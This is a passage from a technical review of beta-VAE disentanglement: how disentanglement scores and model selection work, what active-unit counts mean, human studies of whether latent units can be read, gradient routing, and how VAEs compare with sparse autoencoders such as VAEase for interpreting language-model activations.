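This means that comparing one network at beta = 1 with one at beta = 4 proves little, though beta may still have an effect. The strength accounted for another 22 percentage points, averaged over all six methods.

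With labels, one could train many networks and keep the best, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to choose without them. They compared the disentanglement scores with four quantities that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ordinary VAE objective and the total correlation. None tracked the scores consistently. They also tried choosing the method and regularization strength on one dataset and reusing them on others. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen network, so about 50% would mean that choosing this way didn't help.

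| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Even the top-left figure only concerns the choice of setting. It doesn't help to tell a lucky seed from an unlucky one.

Duan and colleagues replied to this in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019). They trained several networks with the same settings and different seeds, then ranked each network by how closely its units matched those of the others, allowing for changes of order and sign. They reasoned that a dataset has few disentangled codes but many entangled ones, so networks that have found the true factors should have matching units, while entangled networks should differ from one another. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* accepts that the method may help to select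 stable settings.

However, agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than a score based on known factors. In the linear model with unequal variances, every well-trained network finds the principal directions, so the seeds would agree perfectly even if those directions meant nothing to a person. Agreement shows that the data and the architecture determine the code, but it doesn't show whether the code matches the factors of interest.

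Locatello and colleagues also tested a practical argument for disentanglement, that later tasks should need fewer labelled examples. They trained classifiers to recover the factors from each code, and divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably have higher ratios. On dSprites, higher scores tended to go with higher accuracy, but the scores may partly measure how much information a code holds rather than how well it separates the factors. They also note that few of their networks were reliably disentangled, so more disentangled codes might still show a benefit.

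### Scoring without known factors

Outside artificial datasets, nobody has a list of the true factors. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu propose a score for this case, the latent space separation index (LSSI). They change one unit at a time and measure how much each output feature (a pixel, or a column in a table) varies. This gives every unit a profile A_k over the features. They match up the units of several training runs, average the profiles, and compute

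LSSI = c1 · c2 · Σ ‖A_k − A_j‖ / Σ (‖A_k‖ + ‖A_j‖)

Both sums run over all pairs of units, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of absolute values. The fraction is 1 if no two units affect the same feature and 0 if all units have the same profile. The factor c1 is the share of features that at least one unit affects strongly, and c2 lowers the score if one or two units account for most of the effect.

The index therefore measures whether units affect different features, not whether they encode different factors. In the white-spot dataset, a unit for horizontal position and a unit for vertical position would both change pixels all over the canvas. Their profiles, averaged over many images, would be similar, so a perfectly disentangled code would get a low LSSI. The index suits tabular data better, because different factors may affect different columns.

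Lang and colleagues used it to test their own model, bfVAE, which combines a beta-weighted capacity target with FactorVAE's penalty on total correlation. On two simulated tabular datasets with known factors, bfVAE scored best or joint best on the measures of Higgins and colleagues and of Kim and Mnih. LSSI ranked the models in broadly the same order.

The beta-VAE did worse than the ordinary VAE on the larger table, which had 100 columns and six factors. It scored 0.64 on the classifier measure, against 0.99 for the ordinary VAE, and had nine informative units for the six factors. But this beta-VAE probably had a beta below 1, so these results aren't evidence against a high beta. Its reconstruction error was less than half the ordinary VAE's (0.56 against 1.35), and the result of Sikka and colleagues implies that raising beta can't improve reconstruction in a fully trained network.

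The image results are more useful for relating scores to active units:

| Model | CelebA: informative units | CelebA: LSSI | MNIST: informative units | MNIST: LSSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bfVAE | 14 | 0.116 | 7 | 0.184 |
| FactorVAE | 8 | 0.052 | 9 | 0.089 |
| Ordinary VAE | 10 | 0.029 | 10 | 0.078 |
| Beta-VAE | 1 | 0 | 14 | 0.053 |

On MNIST, models with fewer informative units had a higher LSSI. On CelebA, the model with the most informative units had the highest LSSI and the model with only one informative unit had the lowest. The beta-VAE's zero follows from the definition, since c2 is zero when a single unit accounts for the whole effect.

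The count of 14 informative units for the beta-VAE on MNIST is doubtful. Lang and colleagues split each run's units into two groups by their KL terms and count the higher group as informative. A network in which every unit is nearly inactive can therefore still have many "informative" units. This beta-VAE had by far the worst reconstruction error of the models tested on MNIST, and the error was the same to two decimal places in every run, as one would expect if the decoder ignored the code.

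### Whether fewer active units predict a higher score

Raising beta tends to lower the number of active units throughout, while the disentanglement score rises and then falls. Fewer active units therefore go with a higher score only until the score peaks. The best number also depends on the data. On dSprites, the beta-VAE with five active units out of ten did far better than the ordinary VAE, but five would be too few for a dataset with eight factors.

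Switching units off does not cause the improvement either. In the linear model, when a weaker unit switches off, the remaining units still encode the same principal directions. The pressure towards an aligned code grows with beta even when every unit stays active.

A high beta can even make the units look more dependent on one another. Locatello and colleagues found that as regularisation increased, the total correlation of the posterior means generally rose, although that of the sampled codes generally fell. The rise may be partly due to the correlated means of inactive units, which Bonheme observed.

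Once there are fewer active units than factors, the network must either lose some factors or encode more than one in some units. Higgins and colleagues argue that the code then has to be entangled, because the network squeezes all the factors into too few units. But the network can also lose factors, as the simplified model of Burgess and colleagues did when it encoded only the two positions at the lowest capacities.

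The scores treat these outcomes very differently. Suppose there are four factors and each surviving unit encodes exactly one of them perfectly. The scores then depend only on how many factors survive:

| Factors with their own unit | Classifier accuracy | MIG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 25% | 0 |

The classifier can identify every factor without losing accuracy even if one factor has no latent unit. When no unit stays constant within the pairs, the pairs must share the missing factor. If two factors are missing, the classifier can only guess which of them the pairs share.

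In Rossi's networks with 50 latent units, by contrast, DCI disentanglement dropped sharply at beta = 10,000. All 50 units were active at beta = 1 and beta = 10, but only two were still active at beta = 10,000, and each helped to predict several of the 16 factors. The five units with the largest KL terms accounted for 13% of the total KL at beta = 1 and 96% at beta = 10,000. In the networks with 75 and 100 latent units, only one unit was still active at beta = 10,000.

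Completeness held up better, and in the 25-unit code it was highest at this extreme, where only two units were active. As in the overloaded code from the small example, each factor then depends on few units, so completeness can be high even though neither unit has a single meaning. MIG has the same weakness, so it could rise at high beta because more factors share a unit rather than because they are better separated.

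The count of active units is therefore most useful as a warning. If it is below the number of factors, the code can't give every factor its own unit, whatever its score. If it equals or exceeds the number of factors, the code may still be entangled to any degree, as the ordinary VAE on dSprites shows. With photographs or bank records, nobody knows the number of factors, so one can't tell which case applies.

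## Whether people can read the latent units

A disentanglement score compares units with a list of factors and doesn't involve a person, so even a perfect score leaves open whether anyone can understand the units. Papers often run together three claims about a latent unit:

- The unit is active, meaning that it varies with the input and the decoder uses it.
- The unit tracks one generative factor.
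- A person can say what the unit means and predict what changing it will do.

Many active units don't track a single factor. For example, changing one MNIST unit in one direction turned an 8 into a 6, and changing it in the other turned the 8 into a 3.

A unit can also track one factor without being readable. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, built a dataset of curves, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. They gave people a decoder with one control for each of the five factors, including the wave's amplitude and frequency. When the amplitude was low, changing the frequency barely altered the curve, and participants struggled to notice any effect.

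Conversely, people can read some units that mix factors. For example, a unit that encodes the sum of a spot's two coordinates isn't disentangled, but people can see that changing it moves the spot diagonally.

Readability also depends on the reader. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation, while a patient may not understand it. They define interpretability as a match between the model's representation and a particular person's concepts, and argue that disentanglement alone doesn't guarantee this match.

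### Traversals and macaque neurons

The usual evidence that people can read latent units is the latent traversal. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) shows traversals of chairs, faces and rendered scenes in which one property seems to change along each row. A beta-VAE in the paper, trained on 2,100 photographs of faces, had units that appeared to control hairstyle, age, face shape and smiling.

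Higgins and colleagues then compared these units with 159 neurons recorded in an earlier study. The neurons were in face patch AM, a region of the macaque visual system that responds strongly to faces, and the two monkeys had viewed the same 2,100 faces. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a sparse linear regression that predicted its firing rate from all the latent units, then measured how far the prediction relied on a single unit. According to a 2020 preprint of their study, each neuron's score is the completeness measure from DCI, with neurons in place of factors. The overall score, called alignment, gives more weight to neurons with larger regression weights.

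The beta-VAE had higher alignment than every baseline:

- an ordinary VAE and a plain autoencoder with the same architecture
- PCA and independent component analysis
- a classifier with the same encoder, trained to tell the 2,100 faces apart
- VGG-Face, a larger face-recognition network
- the active appearance model, which relies on 80 landmarks placed on each face by hand

The beta-VAE also aligned with the neurons about as well as equally large subsets of the real neurons did. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, alignment fell sharply. The match therefore depends on the particular axes of the code as well as the information it contains.

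Part of the advantage may come from how they selected the networks. They trained 400 beta-VAEs, using 40 values of beta from 0.5 to 20 and ten seeds for each, and kept the 51 whose units agreed best with those of other runs. Across the 400 networks, this agreement correlated at 0.96 with alignment, so selecting for it also selected for alignment. They selected the ordinary VAEs by the value of the training objective instead.

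The match also covers only part of the neural code. For about 10% of the neurons, a single beta-VAE unit accounted for more than half of the variance that the best active appearance model explained with 50 units. Soulos and Isik (2024) note in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* that only a few of the macaque neurons align strongly with single units.

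The alignment between units and neurons is good evidence that the beta-VAE's axes aren't arbitrary, but it is only indirect evidence that people can read them, because a neuron may not respond to a single feature that people can name. If a unit and a neuron both responded to the same mixture of smiling and hair length, they would align just as well as if both responded to smiling alone.

### How well people agree on a name

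DeepMind's summary of the macaque study says the units encode features including age, gender, eye size and the presence of a smile. Human raters often disagreed about what the units encode. Higgins and colleagues showed 300 participants traversals of 11 units, each applied to two faces, and asked them to pick one of 16 labels or "none of the above". On average, 32.1% chose the most popular label for a unit, against 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across units.

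These results are evidence against the hypothesis that the units look meaningless to people. But for a typical unit, about two-thirds of participants rejected the paper's label. Some of the disagreement was between related labels, such as eye size and eye distance, which still predict different changes to a face.

People disagree even on much easier questions. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), participants looked at grids of images that represented dimensions extracted from vision models (not VAEs). They only had to say whether each dimension was semantic, visual, both or neither. Individual raters agreed with the majority 65% of the time.

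Most papers don't ask outside raters. Soulos and Isik trained 480 networks on the CelebA photographs, half of them beta-VAEs and half FactorVAEs, and chose a FactorVAE with 24 units because its units were the most consistent across runs. They then labelled the units themselves, using animated traversals of 15 faces. They agreed on labels for 14 units, accepted one author's label for two more, and classed the remaining eight as entangled.

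Sixteen readable units out of 24 is a respectable result, but some of the labels are imprecise. Three units are labeled "hair", so someone who knew only that label couldn't predict which of three changes a unit would make. Two units are labeled "background", and two others have double labels, such as "lighting/face width".

The entangled units can't be ignored, either. Soulos and Isik used brain scans of people looking at faces to predict the units' values, then tried to identify which face each person had seen. The eight entangled units alone gave better-than-chance accuracy, though adding them to the units with identity-related labels improved accuracy only a little.

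### Where a plausible label fails

A traversal shows how the decoder's output changes when one unit changes, but not everything that makes the encoder change that unit. Before using a unit labeled "smile" to interpret new photographs, one also has to check which photographs give it a high value.

In some traversals of Soulos and Isik's smile unit, the face also acquired sunglasses, probably because people wearing sunglasses in CelebA tend to be smiling. The label "smile" would usually work on similar photographs, but it could often be wrong on a set of unsmiling people in sunglasses. Traversals starting from a few faces without sunglasses might never reveal the problem.

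Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a unit, are one way to examine the encoder. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022) trained 120 disentangling VAEs per dataset and examined one for MNIST, with beta = 10, and one for dSprites. The maps for single units were hard to interpret. One dSprites unit depended on the interior of a square in one image and only on the edges of a square in another. A unit for position or size would also depend on different pixels in different images, so this doesn't prove that the unit mixes factors. But it does mean that a saliency map can't easily confirm a label taken from a traversal.

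Even if every label is right, the code may omit something important. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, trained beta-VAEs on about 1.17 million electrocardiograms (ECGs), each reduced to one typical heartbeat. They used the rising-capacity method of Burgess and colleagues and stopped at four different KL targets. They counted a unit as informative if its KL term exceeded 0.1 nats. They predicted each patient's age from the code to measure how much useful detail it kept.

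| Final KL target (nats) | Informative units | Reconstruction error (mV) | Age error, linear model (years) | Age error, neural network (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 18 | 0.014 | 10.85 | 9.71 |
| 50 | 23 | 0.011 | 10.49 | 9.29 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.010 | 10.17 | 8.93 |
| 200 | 51 | 0.007 | 10.07 | 8.52 |

The 25-nat network failed to reproduce some of the peaks of the QRS complex (the large spike in each heartbeat) and the shape of the T wave that follows, even though its reconstructions had a median correlation of 0.98 with the originals. Cardiologists use both the QRS complex and the T wave in diagnosis. A doctor who understood all 18 units could still miss an abnormal T wave, because the code doesn't contain its shape.

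Raising the KL target restores some of this detail but leaves 51 units to read instead of 18. The neural network predicted age better than the linear model at every target. Patlatzoglou and colleagues take this as a sign that the units are still partly entangled, although age could depend nonlinearly on units that are perfectly separate.

### Asking people to use the units

Ross and colleagues tested whether people understood the latent units by letting them control the units. In their interactive reconstruction task, a participant sees a generated image, a target image, and one slider per latent unit that changes the generated image immediately. The participant has to bring the generated image close enough to the target, with 90% agreement on the artificial datasets and 75% on MNIST, and may skip a question after 30 or 45 seconds. Ross and colleagues expected people who understood the sliders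 to finish more often and with less effort.

Ross and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. One had 90 participants and used dSprites and the curves described above to compare a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE and a "ground-truth" model with one unit per factor. The other had 105 participants, 15 per model, and used MNIST. It added InfoGAN, a beta-TCVAE and a semi-supervised beta-TCVAE, which learned from digit labels to keep the digit's identity in a separate control. The researchers also interviewed 13 students while they worked on the tasks.

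The table gives results for codes with five units. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Dataset | Model | DCI disentanglement | Questions solved | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
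| Curves | Ground truth | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| MNIST | Beta-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Semi-supervised beta-TCVAE | – | 73% | 3.4 |

On the artificial datasets, people did better with more disentangled models. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) also reports a positive relationship across five recommendation models and four datasets, but it measures interpretability with a feature-attribution formula rather than with people.

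Participants found the dSprites VAE much harder to understand than the VAE for curves, even though the table shows the same DCI score for both. The interviews suggest that the difference came from what individual units controlled. The VAE for curves had separate units for the line's slope and height. In the dSprites VAE, two units each moved the shape along a curved diagonal, which one participant found confusing.

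The MNIST results are more relevant to real data, and they are mixed. The ordinary VAE was no easier to use than the plain autoencoder, so a KL term with beta = 1 didn't help. The beta-TCVAE did better, but its advantage over the autoencoder is only suggestive. The published means and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.01, and Ross and colleagues required 0.00011 because they ran 435 tests. They also didn't test a standard beta-VAE with beta above 1 or vary beta within a model, so this table doesn't show the effect of beta.

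Some participants gave up on working out what the autoencoder's sliders meant and moved each one to wherever the agreement score was highest, so they could solve questions without understanding the sliders. This may explain how people solved 38% of the MNIST questions with a code that none of the interviewed students found comprehensible. This strategy could also favour the beta-TCVAE, which reproduces a narrower range of images and so leaves less to search through. Ross and colleagues reply that the semi-supervised model was easier to use than the beta-TCVAE, even though it reconstructs more accurately and therefore has more to search through.

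The researchers' sample probably understates the differences between models on MNIST, because they excluded anyone who solved no questions. They kept only 42% of the people who tried a ten-unit autoencoder, compared with 88% for the ten-unit semi-supervised model.

In the interviews, one student also understood what some of the beta-TCVAE's sliders did but felt that "there's not an agreed upon word for it". The written labels for that model were inconsistent. Different students labelled the same slider "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0". In a study that only collects names of units, like the one with macaque faces, this would count as a failure even if all four students could use the slider well.

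Ross and colleagues compared this task with one based on traversals or example images, where participants had to guess whether a hidden unit's value was low, medium or high. The models barely differed on this second task, and with example images of the curves, people even did better on the autoencoder (81% correct) than on the ground-truth model (65%). Participants matched pictures by eye and didn't need to know what the unit meant or how to use it. Being able to follow a printed traversal is therefore weaker evidence that people can read the unit.

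The number of units matters too. When the semi-supervised model had ten units instead of five, the share of questions solved hardly changed (71%), but the interviewed students agreed less that they understood the units (2.4 out of 5, down from 3.6). *GANSlider* (2022) later used a similar reconstruction task with one to ten sliders on a face generator that isn't a VAE, and ten sliders proved clearly challenging in pilot tests. Switching off surplus units should therefore make a code easier to read, as long as the remaining units don't each end up encoding several factors.

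### When labels supply the meaning

The easiest MNIST model in Ross and colleagues' study had learned from digit labels, and all ten students who tried it mentioned being able to choose the digit. Jacob G-W took this approach further in an experiment described on the forum LessWrong, training a variational autoencoder on MNIST with ten latent units, one for each digit.

The method, gradient routing, controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. For an image of a 5, the encoder computes all ten units as usual and the decoder receives all of them. But during the backward pass, the program blocks the gradient through every unit except the one for 5, so only that unit can adapt to reduce the error on 5s. The loss is the ordinary VAE loss and does not use the labels. After training, the unit with the largest value matched the digit for 92.58% of images. However, the reconstructions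 were poor, and Jacob G-W trained the network a few times to get one suitable for a demonstration.

A commenter objected that the labels had supplied the structure, since deciding which gradients to block requires knowing the digit. The commenter said this was like making a network interpretable by imposing an interpretation on it, and compared it to training ten autoencoders, one per digit, and joining them. Jacob G-W replied that the encoder presumably shares some computation between digits, and that it was surprising that such a simple change made the units specialise.

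The objection holds for discovery. The experiment can't show that a VAE finds digit identity by itself, and the name of each unit was fixed before training, unlike the names of the three active units in Pastrana's labelled network. But someone who already knows which properties matter may not need the model to discover them. It is more useful for that person to know whether each unit contains the property it is named for and nothing else.

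Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Gradient Routing*. They trained an autoencoder with 32 units on MNIST, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. It reproduced 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was nearly constant, so that half contained little information about them. This is a demanding test, because an autoencoder trained on only one group of digits can reconstruct the other well. The method also needed an extra penalty on the size of the code's values.

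They also found that a network can extend a labelled category to examples that were not labelled. In a language model, they routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the network's internal state. Afterwards, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also associated with that coordinate. This partly answers the objection, but it also shows that "California" would be too narrow a name for the coordinate.

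A unit can also carry information that its label leaves out. Cunningham trained autoencoders to compress strings of 2n binary digits into n units, with a penalty that pushed each unit to equal one of the first n digits. The units took values close to those digits, but the network encoded the other n digits in small variations around them. Someone reading the units would get the first n digits right but miss the rest. The noise in a VAE should make this harder, because variations much smaller than sigma don't reach the decoder reliably.

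### Reading a code and explaining another network

Reading a beta-VAE's units shows how that network represents its data, but not why a different network, such as a medical classifier, made a particular decision. Marconato and colleagues distinguish between models that use interpretable concepts to compute their predictions and explainers that translate another model's internal state into concepts afterwards.

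Patlatzoglou and colleagues' linear models are of the former kind. Their only inputs are the beta-VAE's units, so the weight on each unit shows exactly how that unit affects the predicted age. This explanation is faithful to the prediction, but a person still has to interpret the units correctly. With the 200-nat code, however, the linear model's average error was about a year and a half larger than the neural network's.

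Suppose a hospital has a separate classifier that works directly on the full ECG, and someone tries to explain its decisions with the 25-nat code. If the classifier relies on the shape of the T wave, the explanation can't include it, and may instead attribute the decision to a unit that tends to vary with the T wave. Showing that this unit predicts the classifier's output wouldn't show that the classifier uses what the unit encodes, because correlated properties can predict the same output.

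The brain studies face the same difficulty, since they use one network's units to interpret another system. Soulos and Isik caution that even if a unit predicts activity in a brain region well, the region doesn't necessarily encode the property that the unit represents. With an artificial network, researchers can go further by changing that property in the input while holding the others fixed, and checking whether the network's decision changes. A beta-VAE can help generate such inputs, but only for properties that its code retains and separates.

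## How beta-VAE units compare with sparse autoencoder features

Researchers who want to explain a language model usually train a second network on the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this rather than beta-VAEs. An SAE has a very wide code, but only a few of its units are non-zero for any one input.

### Why the code is wide and sparse

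Interpreting a model's individual neurons often fails because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls such neurons polysemantic and describes a shift from studying neurons to studying features, which are often directions in activation space.

A layer with 512 neurons can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks use these extra directions when their inputs are sparse, meaning that few features are present at once. This is called superposition, and it lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, although the features interfere slightly with one another.

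A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by giving each feature its own unit. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, computed the code f and the reconstruction x̂ of an activation vector x as

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i) and x̂ = c + Σ f_i · d_i

Here e_i and d_i are the encoder and decoder weights of unit i, b_i and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

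‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i · ‖d_i‖

The second term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each unit's activation. The factor ‖d_i‖ prevents the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking the code and enlarging the decoder weights, which noise prevents in a VAE.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million units, on a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token (a word or piece of a word). One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in images, although the SAEs were trained only on activations from text. In the largest SAE, 65% of the units were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

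Templeton and colleagues also point out that research on disentanglement generally assumes there are no more features than dimensions. That assumption holds for dSprites, which has five factors and 4,096 pixels, but fails under superposition.

### Six features, two at a time

Suppose there are six features, every input contains exactly two of them, and all 15 pairs are equally common. Each feature initially has its own axis, where the activation is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

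The activations then have five principal directions, each with a variance of 4/15, or about 0.27. The sixth direction has no variance because the six numbers always add up to 2. If s² = 0.01, a VAE with a linear decoder has five active units at any beta below about 26.7 and none above it, so no beta leaves two units active. Because the five variances are equal, any rotation of the code is equally good, and units need not line up with features.

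A six-unit SAE can instead use one unit per feature. If the decoder columns have length 1, a present feature with activation f adds (1 − f)² + λf to the loss, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the two present features have activations of 0.95 and the other four units are exactly zero. The shortfall of 0.05 is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms SAEs.

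If the six features share only four dimensions, and every set of four feature directions is linearly independent, two different pairs of features can never produce the same activation. A code with two non-zero units can therefore still describe every input exactly. But a VAE with a linear decoder can have at most four active units here, however many latent units it has, because surplus units switch off, so it can't give each of the six features its own unit.

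The SAE's sparsity penalty doesn't guarantee the right units either. In the earlier six-dimensional example, an SAE with 15 units, one for each pair of dimensions, needs only one active unit per input.

| Code | Non-zero units per input | Sum of activations before shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unit per feature | 2 | 2.00 |
| One unit per pair | 1 | 1.41 |

The L1 penalty is lower with the pair units, so a wider SAE may learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves. If the strengths of the two features varied independently, a pair unit could no longer reproduce both, and this advantage would shrink.

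### Why a VAE unit tends to be on or off for every input

In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025), Lu, Zhu and colleagues call a code's sparsity fixed if the same units are active for every input, and adaptive if the active units vary by input. They argue that VAEs favour fixed sparsity because of what the decoder receives.

An inactive SAE unit sends the decoder a zero, whereas an inactive VAE unit sends it a random draw from the prior. It is therefore impossible to tell from a VAE unit's value alone whether the unit is active for a given input, since the values of an active unit, pooled over the dataset, also roughly follow the prior. A value of 0.8, for example, could be either close to a meaningful posterior mean or noise from an inactive unit.

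With a linear decoder, the problem has no solution. A unit's noise reaches the output through its decoder column. If the unit is useful for some inputs and pure noise for the rest, the column would have to be non-zero for the useful inputs and zero for the others, but all inputs share one column. The best posterior variance derived earlier, T / (w² + T), doesn't depend on the input either, so sigma must be the same for every input.

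With a nonlinear decoder, some units can stay active for every input and indicate which of the other units to use. This may be how some mixed units arise. Lu and colleagues doubt that this arrangement works well in practice, because it needs a complex decoder. A sufficiently flexible decoder can reconstruct a finite training set from a single active unit, whatever the structure of the data.

### What VAEase changes

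Lu and colleagues' alternative, VAEase, keeps the VAE's encoder, prior and KL term but multiplies each sampled value by one minus its standard deviation before it reaches the decoder:

z̃ = (1 − sigma) · z

The method multiplies each unit's z by 1 − sigma before passing it to the decoder. If a unit has sigma = 1 for some input, the decoder receives exactly 0. If it has sigma = 0.05 and z = 0.8, the decoder receives 0.76. A unit can therefore be off for one input and on for the next without a change in the decoder's weights. The noise that reaches the decoder has variance sigma² · (1 − sigma)², which is zero when sigma is 0 or 1. The method adds no trainable parameters.

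Giving sigma to the decoder as an extra input would fail, because the network could encode the input in the values of sigma, which carry no noise, and make no use of z.

Lu and colleagues prove their main result for data spread over several manifolds, which are smooth surfaces that may have different dimensions. They assume the code has at least as many units as the sum of the manifolds' dimensions. As the decoder's noise variance goes to zero, the best VAEase solution reconstructs the data almost perfectly, and for almost every input the number of active units equals the dimension of that input's manifold. They also prove that for some datasets, the best ordinary VAE has the wrong number of active units on a substantial share of inputs.

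The theorem gives the number of active units but not what they represent. If the strengths in the six-feature example vary independently, the data lie on 15 planes, one per pair of features. The theorem then requires at least 30 units and guarantees that two are active for each input. Six of these units could produce that result if each represented one feature and was shared across pairs. All 30 could also produce it if each pair had its own two units, but each feature would then be spread over five different sets of units. Lu and colleagues' proof uses the second kind of construction.

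Another theorem covers training when the decoder's directions are fixed and known and only their lengths are learned. For a single data point, the VAEase loss then has one minimum, apart from changes of sign, while an SAE's loss can have 2^d local minima, where d is the number of dimensions. This is a reason to expect VAEase to be easier to train, but real networks must also learn the directions, from many data points at once.

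### Experiments with VAEase

Lu and colleagues compared VAEase with an ordinary VAE and three SAEs: one with an L1 penalty, one with a logarithmic penalty, and a top-k SAE, which kept only the k largest units for each input. The VAE and VAEase both learned the decoder's noise variance and used beta = 1.

The first tests used synthetic data on manifolds of known dimension. One dataset had three flat subspaces in 40 dimensions, and the other had four curved manifolds in 100 dimensions. The table shows how many units each model used on each manifold.

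| Data | True dimensions | SAE, L1 | SAE, logarithmic | SAE, top-k | VAE | VAEase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat subspaces | 4, 4, 4 | 10, 11, 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 10, 10, 7 | 13, 13, 13 | 5, 4, 4 |
| Curved manifolds | 5, 5, 10, 10 | 20, 26, 39, 29 | 15, 28, 39, 31 | 10, 12, 18, 19 | 17, 21, 20, 19 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |

As predicted, the VAE used 13 units on every flat subspace, close to their combined dimension of 12. VAEase was almost exactly right on both datasets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the top-k SAE. With k = 4 on the flat subspaces, it used at most four units per input, but it scored 7 to 10 because different points in the same subspace used different units.

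The true dimensions of real data are unknown, so Lu and colleagues aimed for a low reconstruction error with few active units. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, embeddings of Yelp reviews (lists of numbers that represent a text) and about 2.1 million activation vectors from a Pythia language model. Each cell gives the reconstruction error, then the average number of active units.

| Data | SAE, L1 | SAE, logarithmic | SAE, top-k | VAE | VAEase |
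| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 10.4; 19.1 | 9.84; 18.5 | 10.1; 16.0 | 9.81; 18.0 | 9.71; 16.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.69; 19.0 | 8.95; 17.8 | 8.11; 15.0 | 8.42; 18.1 | 8.39; 12.4 |
| Pythia activations | 46.2; 38.2 | 45.1; 58.2 | 45.1; 30.0 | 48.0; 87.9 | 39.5; 22.5 |
| Yelp embeddings | 0.224; 61.9 | 0.230; 56.0 | 0.217; 30.0 | 0.277; 90.0 | 0.187; 16.7 |

The ordinary VAE was competitive on images but had the highest error and the most active units on both kinds of language data. Raising beta would have reduced the number of active units without lowering the error. VAEase did best on both measures on the language data.

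Adaptive sparsity seems to matter much less for MNIST. Lu and colleagues counted the VAEase units that were active for only one image in a pair. The average was 0.31 for images of the same digit and 0.49 for images of different digits, so nearly the same 16 units were active for every image. On Fashion-MNIST, the averages were 0.68 for images from the same class and 2.11 for images from different classes.

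These experiments don't test VAEase in the setting for which researchers use SAEs, with far more units than dimensions. The code had 300 units for the 512-dimensional Pythia activations and 512 units for the 768-dimensional Yelp embeddings, and the codes for the other datasets were also narrower than the data. Lu and colleagues also leave the interpretation of the units outside the scope of their work, so the lower counts don't show that the units are easier to understand.

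### Adding noise to a sparse autoencoder

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, instead started from a top-k SAE and added a normal posterior and a beta-weighted KL term. They hoped that noise would remove fine distinctions and leave more general features. Their model had 2,048 latent units and kept 256 per token. They trained it on 512-dimensional activations from a one-layer language model.

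Implementations often fix sigma at 1 and skip the sampling step. The KL term is then ½ Σ mu², an ordinary squared penalty. Baker and Li confirmed this by matching five implementation details, after which they found no measurable difference between the two kinds of network over 13 random seeds. A squared penalty also favours duplicate units. A value of 2 in one unit adds 4 to Σ mu², while splitting it equally between two units with the same decoder direction adds only 2.

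Reconstruction got much worse with sampling turned on. The ordinary top-k SAE explained 90% of the variance in the activations, while the version with sampling explained 33%, even with a beta of only 0.0001. Removing the KL term raised this only to 35%, so the sampling noise caused most of the drop.

The noise damaged the reconstruction mainly because Baker and Li added it before choosing the 256 largest units. In an ordinary top-k SAE, the typical gap between the 256th and 257th largest values was 0.0001, whereas the smallest sigma their code allowed was about 0.05. In one noisy network, two passes over the same token selected sets of units with an average overlap of 0.11, where identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0.07.

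This is strong evidence against adding noise before a hard top-k selection, but weaker evidence against variational methods in general. Starting with less noise raised the explained variance to 75%, which suggests that training hadn't found the best sigma. VAEase, another variational method, has no top-k step and suppresses the noise of inactive units. Baker and Li's main results also come from only one small model.

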